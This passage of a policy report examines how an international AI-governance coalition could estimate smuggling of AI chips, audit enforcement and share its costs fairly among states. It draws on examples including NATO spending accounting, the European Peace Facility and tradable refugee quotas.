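The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and news reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, adjusts for allegations that may be false, and scales up for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers inside China by how much each one sells. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000. Their similarity is reassuring, but both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

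Most of the uncertainty about the total amount smuggled comes from not knowing what share is detected. Epoch AI guesses 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and treats anything from 10 to 80 percent as plausible. The public allegations amount to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Before any correction for false allegations, that implies a total of 375,000 if 80 percent of smuggling is detected, or 3 million if 10 percent is.

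One disputed case accounts for almost 40 percent of Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In late 2025, at the US government's request, NVIDIA audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and found about 86,000 of the at least 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported. The missing chips make up 111,000 of the list's 282,000 H100-equivalents. NVIDIA later said that it had identified substantially all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If NVIDIA is right, the missing chips should come off the list, though Epoch AI's model does allow for the possibility that none of them went to China.

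CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's later estimate for that year is 169,000. The two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch AI modelled part of its method on CNAS's.

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but some of it may arise because countries record transshipped goods differently.

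A coalition could use these estimates to decide where to put more inspectors, but they are too uncertain to determine how much credit each country should get. A method that starts from indictments could also make a country look worse because it prosecuted more, and no estimate measures how much of the leakage each state along the route could have prevented.

### Audits and test shipments

A coalition could learn more by checking chips whose location it should know. Suppose a state has exported 10,000 chips to approved buyers, and an independent auditor tries to find a random sample of 400. If the auditor finds 392, 2 percent of the sample is missing, which suggests that about 200 of the 10,000 are missing. Allowing for chance, the true number is probably between 100 and 390. This result improves when controls work, unlike a count of seizures, and the exporting state can influence it by choosing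 its buyers more carefully.

Checking a small sample of chips can catch a large diversion but will probably miss a small one. If 100 chips are missing from a data centre that should have 1,000, an inspector who checks 30 at random has about a 96 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 10 are missing, the chance is 26 percent.

Avellar and Grunewald rate several methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. They consider visits to data centres highly effective but costly and intrusive, and video inspections moderately effective. They give a low rating to checking export documents alone. One of their newer ideas is to ask a buyer at short notice to send back particular chips, which the buyer can't do if it no longer has them. Another is to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to signals from trusted servers. They rate both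 as highly effective, though the signals reveal little while chips are in transit or in storage.

Auditors need a list to check against, but the bureau's records show what exporters have shipped over time, not what each data centre holds now. Ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Operators of data centres in a special approval programme must keep them and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty.

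The choice of auditor matters as well. In the Megaspeed case, the seller checked its own customer. Grunewald reports that NVIDIA told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but that two of them denied having any of the company's servers. An independent auditor would have less reason to give a good customer the benefit of the doubt. The bureau could accredit such auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

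Test purchases measure how careful sellers are. Investigators pose as buyers whom an exporter should turn away, and count how often they get the goods. In 2009, for example, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office used a fictitious company to buy a dozen sensitive military and dual-use items from American suppliers.

A coalition could apply the same idea to ports by sending dummy shipments through them. Because it would know how many it had sent, it could calculate a catch rate. If customs officers stopped 15 of 50 test shipments, the rate would be 30 percent, or between 19 and 44 percent after allowing for chance. For a port that seized 30 real chips, this implies that between about 38 and 127 others got through. That range is still wide, but it is based on a test instead of an analogy with tax fraud. The dummies would have to resemble real smuggling, and the port's government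 would have to agree to the tests without knowing when they would come. No AI treaty or published proposal contains such a scheme.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

The closest existing arrangement for jointly seizing dangerous cargo is the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), which President George W. Bush announced in May 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. More than a hundred states have endorsed its short statement of principles, in which they pledge to act against such shipments as far as their own laws and international law allow, to share information and to strengthen their laws where necessary.

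The PSI is deliberately informal. It has no treaty, secretariat or common budget, and its supporters like to call it an activity, not an organisation. It has no capacity key and charges no dues that a credit could reduce. Participants owe no set number of inspections or seizures, and no central body publishes a record of what each has done. The public figures mostly cover endorsements and exercises.

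Governments have occasionally given totals. In 2005 the US Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, said that the United States and ten partners in the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) had cooperated on eleven successful efforts in nine months. She gave few details, so outsiders couldn't tell how many would have happened anyway. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office was still urging American agencies to find a way to measure the results of their PSI work.

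The best-known case shows how hard it would be to assign credit. In October 2003 the German-owned ship *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya for its nuclear weapons programme. American and British intelligence identified the cargo, and the German government asked the ship's owner to divert it. The ship went to an Italian port, where officials removed the parts. American officials called this a success for the PSI, but the State Department official then in charge of non-proliferation later said it had been a separate operation. If participants had earned credit for such work, four governments could have claimed a share, and the shipping company perhaps had the strongest claim.

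Because the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is informal, states can help quietly, and a government that would never sign a treaty on boarding ships may still agree to open one container. But a participant can also endorse the principles and then do nothing, and no record would show it. An AI coalition that copied the PSI would probably gain members quickly, but it couldn't use the arrangement to set dues or answer a complaint about free-riding.

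The United States has supplemented the PSI with agreements that are easier to count. Under its agreement with Liberia, where many foreign-owned ships are registered, American officials can ask to board a suspect ship, and if Liberia doesn't answer within two hours, they may treat that as consent. A port state could promise an AI coalition something similar, such as opening a suspect container within a day of a request. The coalition could count the requests that the port met on time, and a port that met them all would get full credit even if none of the containers held smuggled chips.

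## How states inflate what is counted and what limits it

A government can usually find easier ways to raise its count than doing more work. Suppose a port state earns credit for searching cargo for AI chips. It could report drug searches it was already making as chip searches (relabelling) or value an old scanner at the price of a new one (generous pricing). It and a neighbour could each claim full credit for a joint search (double counting). It could also move officers from tracing new smuggling routes, which earns no credit, to opening containers (effort shifting).

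Relabelling, generous pricing and double counting increase a state's recorded contribution without changing enforcement, while effort shifting can make enforcement worse. A government can often do any of these without saying anything false, so a rule against lying would not stop these practices.

### Rewards that draw effort away

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained effort shifting in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher drills the pupils for the test and spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

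In the simplest version of their model, the best reward for an hour of measured work is

*B*₁ − *kB*₂.

Here *B*₁ is what one more hour of measured work is worth to whoever offers the reward, *B*₂ is what an hour of unmeasured work is worth, and *k* is the number of unmeasured hours people give up for each measured hour they add. Suppose an hour of searching containers is worth 3 to a coalition and an hour of tracing smuggling routes is worth 5. If each extra hour of searching takes half an hour from tracing, the best reward is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, a sixth of what the search is worth. If it takes a full hour, the formula gives −2, and the coalition should not reward searches.

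Suppose a customs service splits 100 hours equally between searching, which produces 3 units of value per hour, and tracing, which produces 5. Its total is 50 × 3 + 50 × 5 = 400. If it then moves 30 hours from tracing to searching because searches earn credit, it reports 60 percent more searching, but its total falls to 80 × 3 + 20 × 5 = 340.

The damage depends on *k*. If a state hires new officers to earn the credit, it takes nobody off other work, so *k* is close to zero and a full reward does no harm. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure ones to different people. A coalition could reward searches by customs officers and ask members to leave tracing to a separate unit with a fixed budget, but a finance ministry could still move money between the two.

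Effort shifting and relabelling are hard to tell apart in published figures because both raise the count. In March 2026, DW listed ten NATO members whose reported defence spending for 2025 was between 2.00 and 2.05 percent of GDP, just above the old guideline. This clustering proves little by itself, since a government that honestly aims for 2 percent will also land slightly above it. But when NATO revised its figures, three of the ten, Albania, Czechia and Slovenia, were below 2 percent.

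### NATO's 1.5 percent category

Relabelling is easiest where nobody has defined the category precisely. In 2025, NATO's members pledged 3.5 percent of GDP for core defence and, in a looser commitment, agreed to "account for up to 1.5%" more in broader investments. These include protecting critical infrastructure, defending networks, preparing civilians for emergencies and strengthening the defence industry. Under this wording, members have to account for the money, which is easier than increasing their spending.

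The Atlantic Council's *NATO's spending pledge is no invitation for creative accounting* (2025) criticizes the summit declaration for giving no list of eligible items and no reporting standards. A definition followed, and Table.Briefings' *Security-related expenditure* (2025) describes a four-page NATO document that is still vague. The Czech Ministry of Defence's *Poskytnutí informací* (2026) cites a definition of security-related spending alongside the older one for core spending. In April 2026 a member of the British parliament asked the government when it would determine what counted. Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, repeated NATO's general categories in the government's reply. According to Westminster Brief, a parliamentary committee had heard that Britain would probably reach 1.5 percent by 2027, but got only vague answers about what the money would buy.

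In July 2026 NATO expected 17 members to meet the 1.5 percent target that year but only five to meet the 3.5 percent target, according to its *Defence Investment Update* (2026). *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (Bayer, 2026) lists the five as Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece. Nobody outside NATO can easily check what the 17 counted, because the official spending figures leave out spending under the 1.5 percent target, as ICDS points out.

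A loose definition would explain the gap between 17 and five, but so would a target closer to what members already spent. Governments were paying for ports, power grids and cybersecurity long before the pledge, so many may have started close to 1.5 percent and met the target early without inflating what they counted. On core defence, by contrast, European members and Canada together spent 2.3 percent of GDP in 2025 and still needed another 1.2 points.

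Distinguishing an easy target from relabelling would require applying one definition to both old and new budgets. If a member's 2024 budget already contained qualifying items worth 1.4 percent of GDP, the target was easy to meet. If it contained 0.8 percent, and the member now reports 1.5 percent for the same programmes, it has relabelled them. NATO has not published such a comparison.

In April 2026 the Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge* proposed designing the categories so that the target is "neither unattainable nor already met". It also proposed counting private companies' spending, including what cybersecurity laws already require of them. That spending may well improve security, but counting it would make the target easier to meet without any new effort. The target of 1.5 percent of the members' combined GDP is about $825 billion a year.

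### Italy's bridge and its police

Italy shows how far a government may try to stretch a definition. In 2025 officials reportedly considered counting a planned €13.5 billion bridge from the mainland to Sicily towards the 1.5 percent (Kington, 2025, *Italy disavows plan to count massive Sicily bridge as NATO spending*). The transport minister called the bridge "evidently dual use" because troops could cross it too. Equita, an Italian investment bank, called the idea "opportunistic accounting" and estimated that construction would cost around €4 billion a year at its peak. That would have been about 13 percent of the roughly €30 billion Italy needs each year to reach 1.5 percent. After the American ambassador to NATO objected publicly, the transport ministry said it had earmarked no defence funds for the bridge and that using NATO resources was not on the agenda.

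Italy had more success with its police. In 2025 it needed another €8.7 billion to reach the old 2 percent guideline, according to Defense News' *In Italy, a bridge to Sicily may offer piece to NATO spending* (2025). The options included reclassifying the tax police, who come under military command in wartime, and parts of the coast guard. A former Italian envoy to NATO told Amante and Fonte that counting police and coast guards was unusual but would not necessarily break the rules.

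Italy's defence budget for 2025 was €35.5 billion, but the country reported €45.3 billion to NATO, which took note of the recount. IAI (2026), an Italian research institute, says the reported figure includes the deployable part of the Carabinieri, a military police force, but that the exact breakdown of the almost €10 billion difference is still unclear. Some of the difference may be proper, since NATO's definition allows such forces in part, but an outsider can't tell how much.

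Italy planned to raise its total for defence and security by 0.71 percentage points in 2026, to 2.8 percent of GDP. *Italy's Meloni urges NATO rethink on defence spending as Rome lifts outlays* (Balmer, 2026) reports that most of the increase comes from domestic security, including police duties. NATO puts Italy's core defence spending that year at 2.1 percent, so nearly all of the increase seems to fall outside core defence. Military spending is unpopular with many Italian voters, and an election is due in 2027 (Reuters, *NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets*, 2026). Counting the police let the government satisfy its allies without buying many more weapons.

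Counting such things has a serious defence. The Atlantic Council's 2025 article argues that a brigade can't deploy if bridges are too weak to carry it, and that command networks fail if a cyberattack cuts civilian power. Countries near Russia have suffered repeated sabotage of their energy supplies and other infrastructure, and a police officer guarding a power station helps to prevent it. But if the officer was already guarding it last year, counting the work now makes the alliance no safer. Resilience spending can therefore be necessary even when much of the reported increase adds no protection.

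The article proposes counting only genuine improvements for military use, such as reinforcing a bridge to carry heavy armour, and not the whole cost of a new railway. If making the €13.5 billion bridge strong enough for tanks added €300 million to its cost (an invented figure), Italy could count only the €300 million. This works for construction because engineers can price the stronger version separately, but nobody can price the part of a police patrol that deters saboteurs.

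Climate finance has the same problem. Britain promised £11.6 billion of climate finance for poorer countries over the five years to March 2026. In 2023, with the target in doubt, the government changed what it counted. For example, it began counting 30 percent of humanitarian aid to the countries most vulnerable to climate change, whatever the project. In 2024 the Independent Commission for Aid Impact, the watchdog for British aid, found that the changes added about £1.7 billion to the total, or 15 percent of the promise, without any new money. The government replied that it had moved closer to other donors' methods. If so, those donors' totals may need checking too.

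### Old weapons at the price of new ones

The European Peace Facility, an EU fund outside the ordinary budget, repays members for part of the arms they give Ukraine. Members pay into it according to the size of their economies. By early 2023 it repaid every member 84 percent of the price, but governments had not agreed how to calculate the price. According to LRT's *Estonia raises eyebrows claiming reimbursement for aid to Ukraine* (2023), which summarises a Politico report, six countries based their claims on the price of new equipment. Finland claimed 100 percent of that price, Latvia 99, Lithuania 93, Estonia 91, France 71 and Sweden 26. Estonia claimed the most money, more than €160 million, and received €134 million. One diplomat said Estonia had sent old Soviet Strela missiles and claimed the price of modern American Stingers.

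At a rate of 84 percent, a state gains whenever the claimed price is more than about 1.19 times (1/0.84) what the weapon is worth. A small country also pays very little of the cost of its own claims. Each extra euro Estonia claimed brought in 84 cents and, because Estonia has around 0.2 percent of the EU's economy, raised its own payments by a fraction of a cent.

Estonia's defence ministry replied that it had followed the facility's rules, according to DW's *Estonia* (2023). It said it had asked for the cost of new equipment only where manufacturers no longer made the old type and its own forces had to replace what they gave away. Estonia was also hardly making a profit on its aid overall. ERR News' *Estonia to get further €21 million for weapons given to Ukraine* put its expected repayments at €156 million, about half the value of the arms it had sent, though that value may be based partly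 on the price of new weapons.

An invented example shows why both sides were partly right. Suppose a new missile costs €100,000 and lasts 20 years, and Estonia gives away an old one with five years left. It must spend €100,000 now to avoid a gap in its defences. But it would have had to replace the missile in five years anyway, so, ignoring interest and any difference in quality, it loses five years of use, worth €25,000. A repayment of €84,000 would not cover the replacement, but it would be more than three times Estonia's actual loss. The fund could have paid €25,000 as a grant and lent the remaining €75,000.

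Luigi Scazzieri of the Centre for European Reform told DW that the money would run out very quickly if everyone claimed the price of new equipment. If a fund's size is fixed, one member's generous pricing reduces what the others get. Suppose a fund of €84 million receives honest claims totaling €100 million, so it can pay 84 percent of each. If one member doubles its €10 million claim, the rate falls to 76 percent. That member's payment rises from €8.4 million to €15.3 million, and the others together lose €6.9 million.

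In March 2024 EU governments added €5 billion for Ukraine to the facility and began moving from repaying members for old stocks to buying new weapons jointly. New weapons come with an invoice, which largely avoids the argument about price. But the same agreement let members count part of the arms they gave directly to Ukraine against what they owed the facility, as Germany had wanted, and those arms still need to be priced.

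Congress had limited the value of weapons the president could send to Ukraine from American stocks. The armed services valued many of them at replacement cost, when they should have used the purchase price less depreciation. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had overstated the value by $6.2 billion over two years, so another $6.2 billion of weapons could be sent under the limit. The Government Accountability Office reported another $2 billion of such errors in 2024.

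A state has an incentive to put a high price on an old missile when it wants repayment and a low price on the same missile when it faces a spending limit. A coalition would have to choose one basis for prices before its members knew which they would prefer.

The facility also makes double counting easy. Estonia can report that it gave Ukraine €160 million worth of arms, and the EU can report that it spent €134 million on those arms. Both reports are true, but adding them gives €294 million of aid, nearly twice what Estonia claimed for the weapons. NATO's donor-only rule for aid between members avoids this.

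### What the remedies prevent and cost

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of what counts | Relabelling | Leaves out useful work that nobody foresaw |
| Common prices | Generous pricing | Favours the cheapest version that qualifies |
| Approval beforehand | Relabelling and generous pricing | Takes months and can't cover surprises |
| Outside audit | False claims and much double counting | Needs access to records, some of them secret |
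| Review by other members | Claims that stretch the rules | Members may go easy on one another |
| Repayment | Keeping the gain from a bad claim | Works only if someone discovers it |

A closed list is also easier for reviewers to enforce. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Sustainability for resilience* contrasts NATO's mature procedures for the 3.5 percent with its opaque definition of the 1.5 percent. In 2026 NATO used the core definition to challenge figures from Czechia, Slovenia and Albania. NATO sources said some of the figures first published for 2025 were wrong, and officials asked the three governments to review and resubmit theirs (Murray 2026, *Albania NATO summit hangs in balance as US slams security 'free riders'*).

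Czech prime minister Andrej Babiš said that his country reported defence spending of 2.01 percent of GDP for 2025 but that NATO, after its review, recognised 1.85 percent, according to Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO's 2% defense spending target* (2026). For 2026, Czechia reported 2.06 percent and NATO recognised 1.78 percent. The government had classified several infrastructure projects as defence, above all a motorway to the Polish border, according to European Pravda's *Why Czechia wants to cut defence spending* (2026). NATO troops might well use the motorway one day, but it would mostly serve ordinary drivers. The previous Czech government insists that it met NATO's 2 percent guideline in 2025.

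However, the review came after governments had enjoyed several months of credit for reaching 2 percent. NATO has no fines, so it put pressure on Albania by leaving the country's name out of a draft that should have confirmed it as host of the 2027 summit. ICDS still listed Albania as the host after the leaders met in July, so the threat seems not to have been carried out.

Reviewers may also be more lenient with some members than with others. In 2025 the defence analyst Alessandro Marrone told Defense News that NATO would probably not make a fuss about Italy's creative accounting, and guessed that Italy and other countries had talked to NATO beforehand. Members that expect to need leniency have a reason to grant it. The United States had no such need, and the Messina bridge suggests that a large member in that position can do more than a committee. But a coalition led by the United States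 and China could hardly rely on either to police the other's allies fairly.

An outside auditor has less reason to be lenient but often has less power too. The aid watchdog could tell parliament that Britain had counted £1.7 billion without spending more, but it couldn't make the government withdraw the claim. An AI coalition could agree in advance that a member loses credit for any claim an auditor rejects.

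Repayment alone is still a weak deterrent. If auditors examine one claim in ten and a government inflates its claim by $10 million, it expects to repay $1 million on average and keep $9 million. If auditors catch a share *p* of inflated claims, the penalty must exceed 1/*p* times the inflated amount to make cheating unprofitable, which here means more than $100 million. Few governments would agree to a penalty that large. A coalition could more realistically audit every large claim and a random sample of small ones.

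Approving contributions beforehand avoids most of these problems, because nobody has to withdraw credit later. The test-ban organisation credits monitoring stations this way, and British climate finance might have looked different if the recipients had approved the counting rules in advance. Chip seizures can't be scheduled, so the coalition could approve the price and the standard of proof beforehand and leave the number of chips open.

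None of the six remedies deals well with effort shifting, and some make it worse. A shorter list of what counts excludes more useful work, and strict audits reward the tasks with the best paperwork. Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests smaller rewards for the tasks on the list, even when auditors can verify all of them.

### Claims that no auditor could check

The table applies the remedies to the four AI contributions. Its rules are inferred from the cases above, and no AI treaty or published proposal contains them.

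| Contribution | Likely inflation | Best available check | Claim that nobody could audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on covert training runs | Relabelling existing spying as work for the coalition | Confirm leads by inspection | The share of a secret budget spent on AI, and leads withheld |
| Hosting inspectors | High bills for escorts and interrupted work | Inspectors' own records and common daily rates | The value of secrets exposed |
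| Seizing smuggled chips | Counting drug searches, or the same chips twice | Serial numbers and a sample of searches | Smuggling that searches deterred |
| Running export controls | Padding the number of refused licences | Licence files and interviews with buyers | Sales that would have happened without the control |

Seizure counts look the easiest to protect from inflation. If the coalition recorded each seized chip's serial number, no one could claim it again at a second port, and a state that returned chips to the market could not seize them again for more credit. Two states that worked together on a seizure would have to divide one credit between them. The coalition could also store or destroy the chips itself, so that auditors could count them.

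A ministry that earns credit for each export licence it refuses could ask a friendly company to apply for exports it has no intention of making, and then turn the applications down. All the paperwork would be genuine. An auditor could ask the named buyer whether it had ordered the chips, but a forbidden buyer has little reason to answer and might deny a real order. Giving fixed credit for a working licensing office, however many applications it refuses, removes the reason to invent them.

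Relabelling is the biggest danger for intelligence contributions, because agencies already collect so much on their rivals. There is a small precedent in NATO. Full Fact's *UK defence spending* explains that Britain's 2025 spending review promised to raise defence spending to 2.6 percent of GDP from April 2027, partly by increasing the share of intelligence spending that qualifies under NATO's rules. Some of that may be new money, but the public can't check because the details of intelligence budgets are secret. Earlier British governments had at times met the 2 percent target by reclassifying spending, according to a parliamentary committee cited by the Institute for Government.

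An AI coalition would find this much harder to police than an alliance does. Suppose an agency spends $10 billion a year, and its government says that 4 percent of this goes on finding covert training runs. Raising the stated share to 6 percent adds $200 million to the claim without reassigning any analysts. One satellite may photograph both missile bases and data centres, so even an honest official could defend a range of answers. To check the share, an auditor would need to see what the satellite was looking for, which the agency must hide from other members of the coalition.

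## One score, separate duties or payment for services

A coalition that can't audit every claim can still decide how much depends on those claims. It could convert all contributions into one score, set separate minimum duties that states may not trade, collect cash to buy services, or ask states to publish pledges for other members to review. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to separate duties, because it requires most parties to take certain actions but not to pay dues. No AI treaty or published proposal compares the four designs, so the evidence has to come from alliances and refugee protection.

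An invented coalition of four states illustrates the differences. Enforcement costs 1,000 units a year, and the inspectorate needs 300 in cash. Under the capacity key, state A owes 400 units, B 300, C 200 and D 100. A has the best satellites, only B makes a machine that chip factories need, C lends equipment, and D is a small country with low wages and a busy port.

### One score with a cap on credit

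The argument for a single score starts from the idea that states with a common aim should share the cost according to their means. The coalition needs a certain amount of enforcement, but it doesn't matter who supplies which part. States differ in what they can supply cheaply, so if the coalition converts all contributions into units at agreed rates and lets each state choose what to supply, it should get the enforcement it needs at the lowest total cost.

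The second premise is false for anything that the coalition needs in a particular form, such as cash. Suppose the four states claim in-kind credits of 380, 270, 150 and 90. These credits cover 890 of the 1,000 units, so the states pay only 110 in cash. But the coalition needs cash to pay its inspectors, and in-kind contributions such as satellite images don't provide it. The obvious remedy is to cap each state's credit, in this example at 70 percent of its dues.

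| State | Dues | Credit claimed | Cash without a cap | Credit under the cap | Cash under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 380 | 20 | 280 | 120 |
| B | 300 | 270 | 30 | 210 | 90 |
| C | 200 | 150 | 50 | 140 | 60 |
| D | 100 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 890 | 110 | 700 | 300 |

If all four pay, the cap guarantees at least 300 units of cash whatever they claim. The cap needn't be the same for everyone. The coalition could let D use its whole claim of 90 and recover the lost 20 units by lowering A's cap from 70 to 65 percent, so leniency towards small states requires only a small change to a large state's cap.

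But a cap doesn't correct inflated claims. Suppose every state overstates its work by a quarter, so that the 890 units claimed are really worth 712. If the states deliver everything they listed, the coalition gets 1,012 units, including 300 in cash, and may notice nothing wrong, although C has supplied only 180 of its 200. The total is this high only because 190 of the claimed units earn no credit, and governments will probably stop supplying those. If each state does just enough to reach its cap, the 700 units of credit represent 560 units of real work. The coalition then gets 860 units while its accounts show 1,000.

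If the coalition guessed how much states had exaggerated, it could cut every claim by a fifth. That would correct these four claims, but it would punish any honest state and give it a reason to exaggerate next year. Lowering the cap to 50 percent would reduce the loss from 140 units to 100, because less would depend on claims. But it would also force states to pay cash where they could have done useful work more cheaply.

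### Duties that states cannot trade

One argument for separate duties is that some tasks can be done by only one state. Only D can search its port, and A's extra satellites don't make up for a missed search, because smugglers can still use the port. If states may swap duties, they will also tend to trade away the ones they find most awkward, which may be those the coalition most needs. The coalition should therefore set a minimum for each task and not let extra work on one excuse a shortfall on another.

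The European Union's solidarity pool lets members pay instead of taking in asylum seekers, and its record supports the premise about awkward duties. When ministers agreed on the 2027 pool on 3 December, only France, Germany and Romania offered to take in people in any number, and most other contributors chose to pay, according to EUalive's *Six EU countries exempted from migrant relocation quotas under new solidarity pool* (2026). The reference number for 2026 was 21,000 relocations, but Euronews' *EU to relocate just 1,283 asylum seekers in 2026* (2026) puts the actual number at about 6 percent of that.

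The EU has also tried quotas without this choice. In 2015 it decided to relocate 160,000 people from Greece and Italy, overruling several Eastern European governments, and paid the receiving country €6,000 for each person. According to IZA World of Labor's *Can market mechanisms solve the refugee crisis?*, only about 35,000 moved, or 22 percent of the target. That is poor but much better than 6 percent. The comparison is loose, because far more people were arriving in 2015 and the new pool has applied only since June. Some of the countries under pressure may also prefer money. But the option to pay hasn't won over Hungary, the most reluctant government, which refuses to apply the new rules at all, according to Paulic's *Most EU countries have advanced aid pledges under first solidarity pool*.

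Separate duties prevent specialisation, which is a serious drawback. Suppose the coalition needs 400 units of satellite analysis and 300 units of inspectors' time, and divides both by the capacity key. D then owes 40 units of satellite analysis, which cost it 3 each because it has no satellites, while A could supply them for 1 each. Lending inspectors costs A 2 per unit but D only 1. If A took over D's 40 units of analysis and D took over 40 units of A's inspection work, A would save 40 and D would save 80. Without the swap, D's satellite duty alone would cost it 120, more than its entire dues.

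*Refugee Quota Trading within the Context of EU-ENP Cooperation* (Gerver, 2013) describes a similar idea from the political scientist Eiko Thielemann. One state would concentrate on peacekeeping, so that fewer people have to flee, and another would concentrate on asylum.

Defenders of separate duties can accept such swaps where one state's work replaces another's. Satellite analysis and lent inspectors meet that condition, but port searches don't. A coalition could therefore fix some minimums and let states choose how to supply the rest. McInnis and Fata's *From Burden Sharing to Responsibility Sharing* makes a similar proposal for NATO, recommending that members spend at least 2 percent of GDP on defence and up to another 2 percent on wider security. Extra spending on resilience would not excuse a member from the defence minimum. It also suggests that NATO consider counting help that fills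 a gap left by another ally's contribution, as when Britain agreed to send tanks to Poland when Poland sent tanks to Ukraine.

### Tradable refugee quotas

For almost thirty years, economists and lawyers have debated how far to let states trade their duties. In 1997 the legal scholar Peter Schuck proposed that a group of states accept refugee quotas in proportion to their capacity and let any member pay another to take over part of its quota. Schuck compared this to insurance, because a state with few refugees today might join for fear of a large influx later. Fernández-Huertas Moraga and Rapoport (2015), in *Tradable Refugee-admission Quotas and EU Asylum Policy*, adapted the idea for the EU and added a system to match refugees with countries according to both sides' preferences.

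The expected gain comes from differences in countries' costs. The IZA World of Labor article simulates a market for the 160,000 refugee places of 2015. It assumes that each extra refugee costs a country more than the last, and that hosting costs more where more people oppose protecting refugees. Hungary would pay to reduce its quota by 1,550, and Sweden would accept 4,262 more refugees. States would trade 23 percent of the quotas, and their total costs would fall by 28.7 percent. But the size of the saving depends on the assumed costs, and no group of states has tried such a market.

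The proposal would pay a country for the refugees it receives, not for the quota it takes on. Otherwise a government could collect money for a large quota and then make itself so unattractive that nobody came. An AI coalition would need the same rule, or a state could, for example, be paid to take over another's port inspections and then not open the containers.

A deeper problem is that states also benefit from each other's work. *Tradable immigration quotas revisited* (Hagen, 2022) proves that a quota market then generally fails to produce the cheapest division. Suppose, using invented figures that follow Hagen's example, that supplying *m* units costs either of two states *m*²/2. Every unit, whoever supplies it, is worth 8 to one state and 2 to the other. They want 16 units between them. The cheapest division is 8 each, at a total cost of 64. But the more concerned state counts its own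 benefit of 8 from each unit it supplies, so it will do the work for less money than the other state would. Trading stops when it supplies 11 units and the other supplies 5, at a total cost of 73.

The market outcome is still better than no agreement. Acting alone, the two states would supply 8 and 2 units, for a joint benefit of 100, a cost of 34 and a net gain of 66. The market yields a net gain of 87, and the cheapest division yields 96. Hagen also points out that the problem disappears if each state realises that the total is fixed and that another state will therefore supply any unit it sells. If states don't reason that way, the coalition could correct the market by giving each one its own exchange rate. To set those rates, it would have to know how much each state values the result, which governments have strong reasons to hide.

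Gerver objects that paying a state not to deport refugees to danger treats a moral duty as optional. The state should refrain whether or not anyone pays it, just as people should refrain from terrible crimes whether or not they are rewarded. Supporters of the market reply that states trade quotas, not people, and that the EU already pays governments to accept refugees. This answers the complaint that the market puts a price on human beings, but not Gerver's point about duties.

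For AI, the moral objection applies to paying a state to abandon a prohibited training run or to admit inspectors to its own data centres. Letting a government pay to avoid either duty would defeat the agreement. The objection is much weaker against trading satellite analysis for the loan of inspectors, because no state has a special obligation to supply one rather than the other.

### Cash dues and purchased services

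The coalition could collect all 1,000 units in cash, keep 300 for the inspectorate and spend 700 on services, instead of crediting members for what they choose to supply. This design assumes that the coalition knows better than individual members what it lacks, and that it can compare offers and refuse bad ones. Cash can also pay suppliers that owe no dues. Taiwan, for example, could sell the coalition help with tracking chips without joining it, but a credit against dues would be useless to a non-member.

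The final payments may look the same as under the capped score. If the coalition buys 280 units of services from A, A pays 400 and gets 280 back, for a net payment of 120. But A has to find a willing buyer first. If A exaggerates the value of its images by a quarter, the coalition can buy comparable images from someone else, if anyone sells them. If no one does, the coalition's 700 units of cash buy only 560 units of real work, the same loss as before.

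Sole suppliers are therefore the main weakness of this design. B can set its own price for controlling exports of its machine, and D can do the same for searching its port. Some governments may also refuse to sell at any price. According to Gerver, when Uzbek refugees fled to Kyrgyzstan in 2005, only Romania agreed to take them, although it was not yet in the EU and couldn't receive the European money available to members that did so.

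A treaty can address this by keeping such tasks as duties and buying only what several states could supply. The treaty would still depend on members paying on time. If A paid nothing for a year, the coalition would lose 400 units of cash, compared with 120 under the capped score. The UN's debts to countries that supply peacekeepers suggest that missed payments are a real danger.

### Published pledges without a score

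Governments may refuse to accept a score that others calculate, and nobody has a convincing price for some of the most valuable contributions. Governments also dislike breaking specific promises in public. These are reasons to let each state publish what it will do and have other members review its performance in words rather than with a score. A might promise to watch a certain region for new data centres, and D to open suspect containers within a day.

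Every state could keep its pledge and the coalition could still fall short. If A to D pledged the same work and cash as under the uncapped score, the inspectorate would again receive 110 units instead of 300, and reviewers would have no broken promise to criticise. Pledges can also be too vague to review. *Principles for Responsibility Sharing* describes the 2016 New York Declaration for Refugees and Migrants, which made sharing responsibility a central commitment, as "long on principles but short on specific commitments".

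The coalition could reduce this problem by announcing what it needs before anyone pledges, and by reopening pledging if the total falls short. The EU does part of this through a forum, chaired by the European Commission, that matches governments' pledges with the needs of the countries under pressure. For cash, though, a binding minimum seems safer than another round of appeals.

Publication also conflicts with the need for secrecy, since A can hardly announce which regions its satellites watch. Even ordinary bargaining positions are sensitive. When EU governments agreed on the 2026 pool, they kept the country figures confidential, according to Agence Europe's *Solidarity Pool*, but the bulletin's next issue printed several of them in *Annual solidarity pool under 'Pact'*. A leak like that embarrasses a minister, but a leaked list of satellite targets would help a country that was cheating.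 Governments sometimes withhold more than they need to, however. McInnis and Fata say that much of NATO's unpublished reporting on what members deliver is not classified, and they want the alliance to release it.

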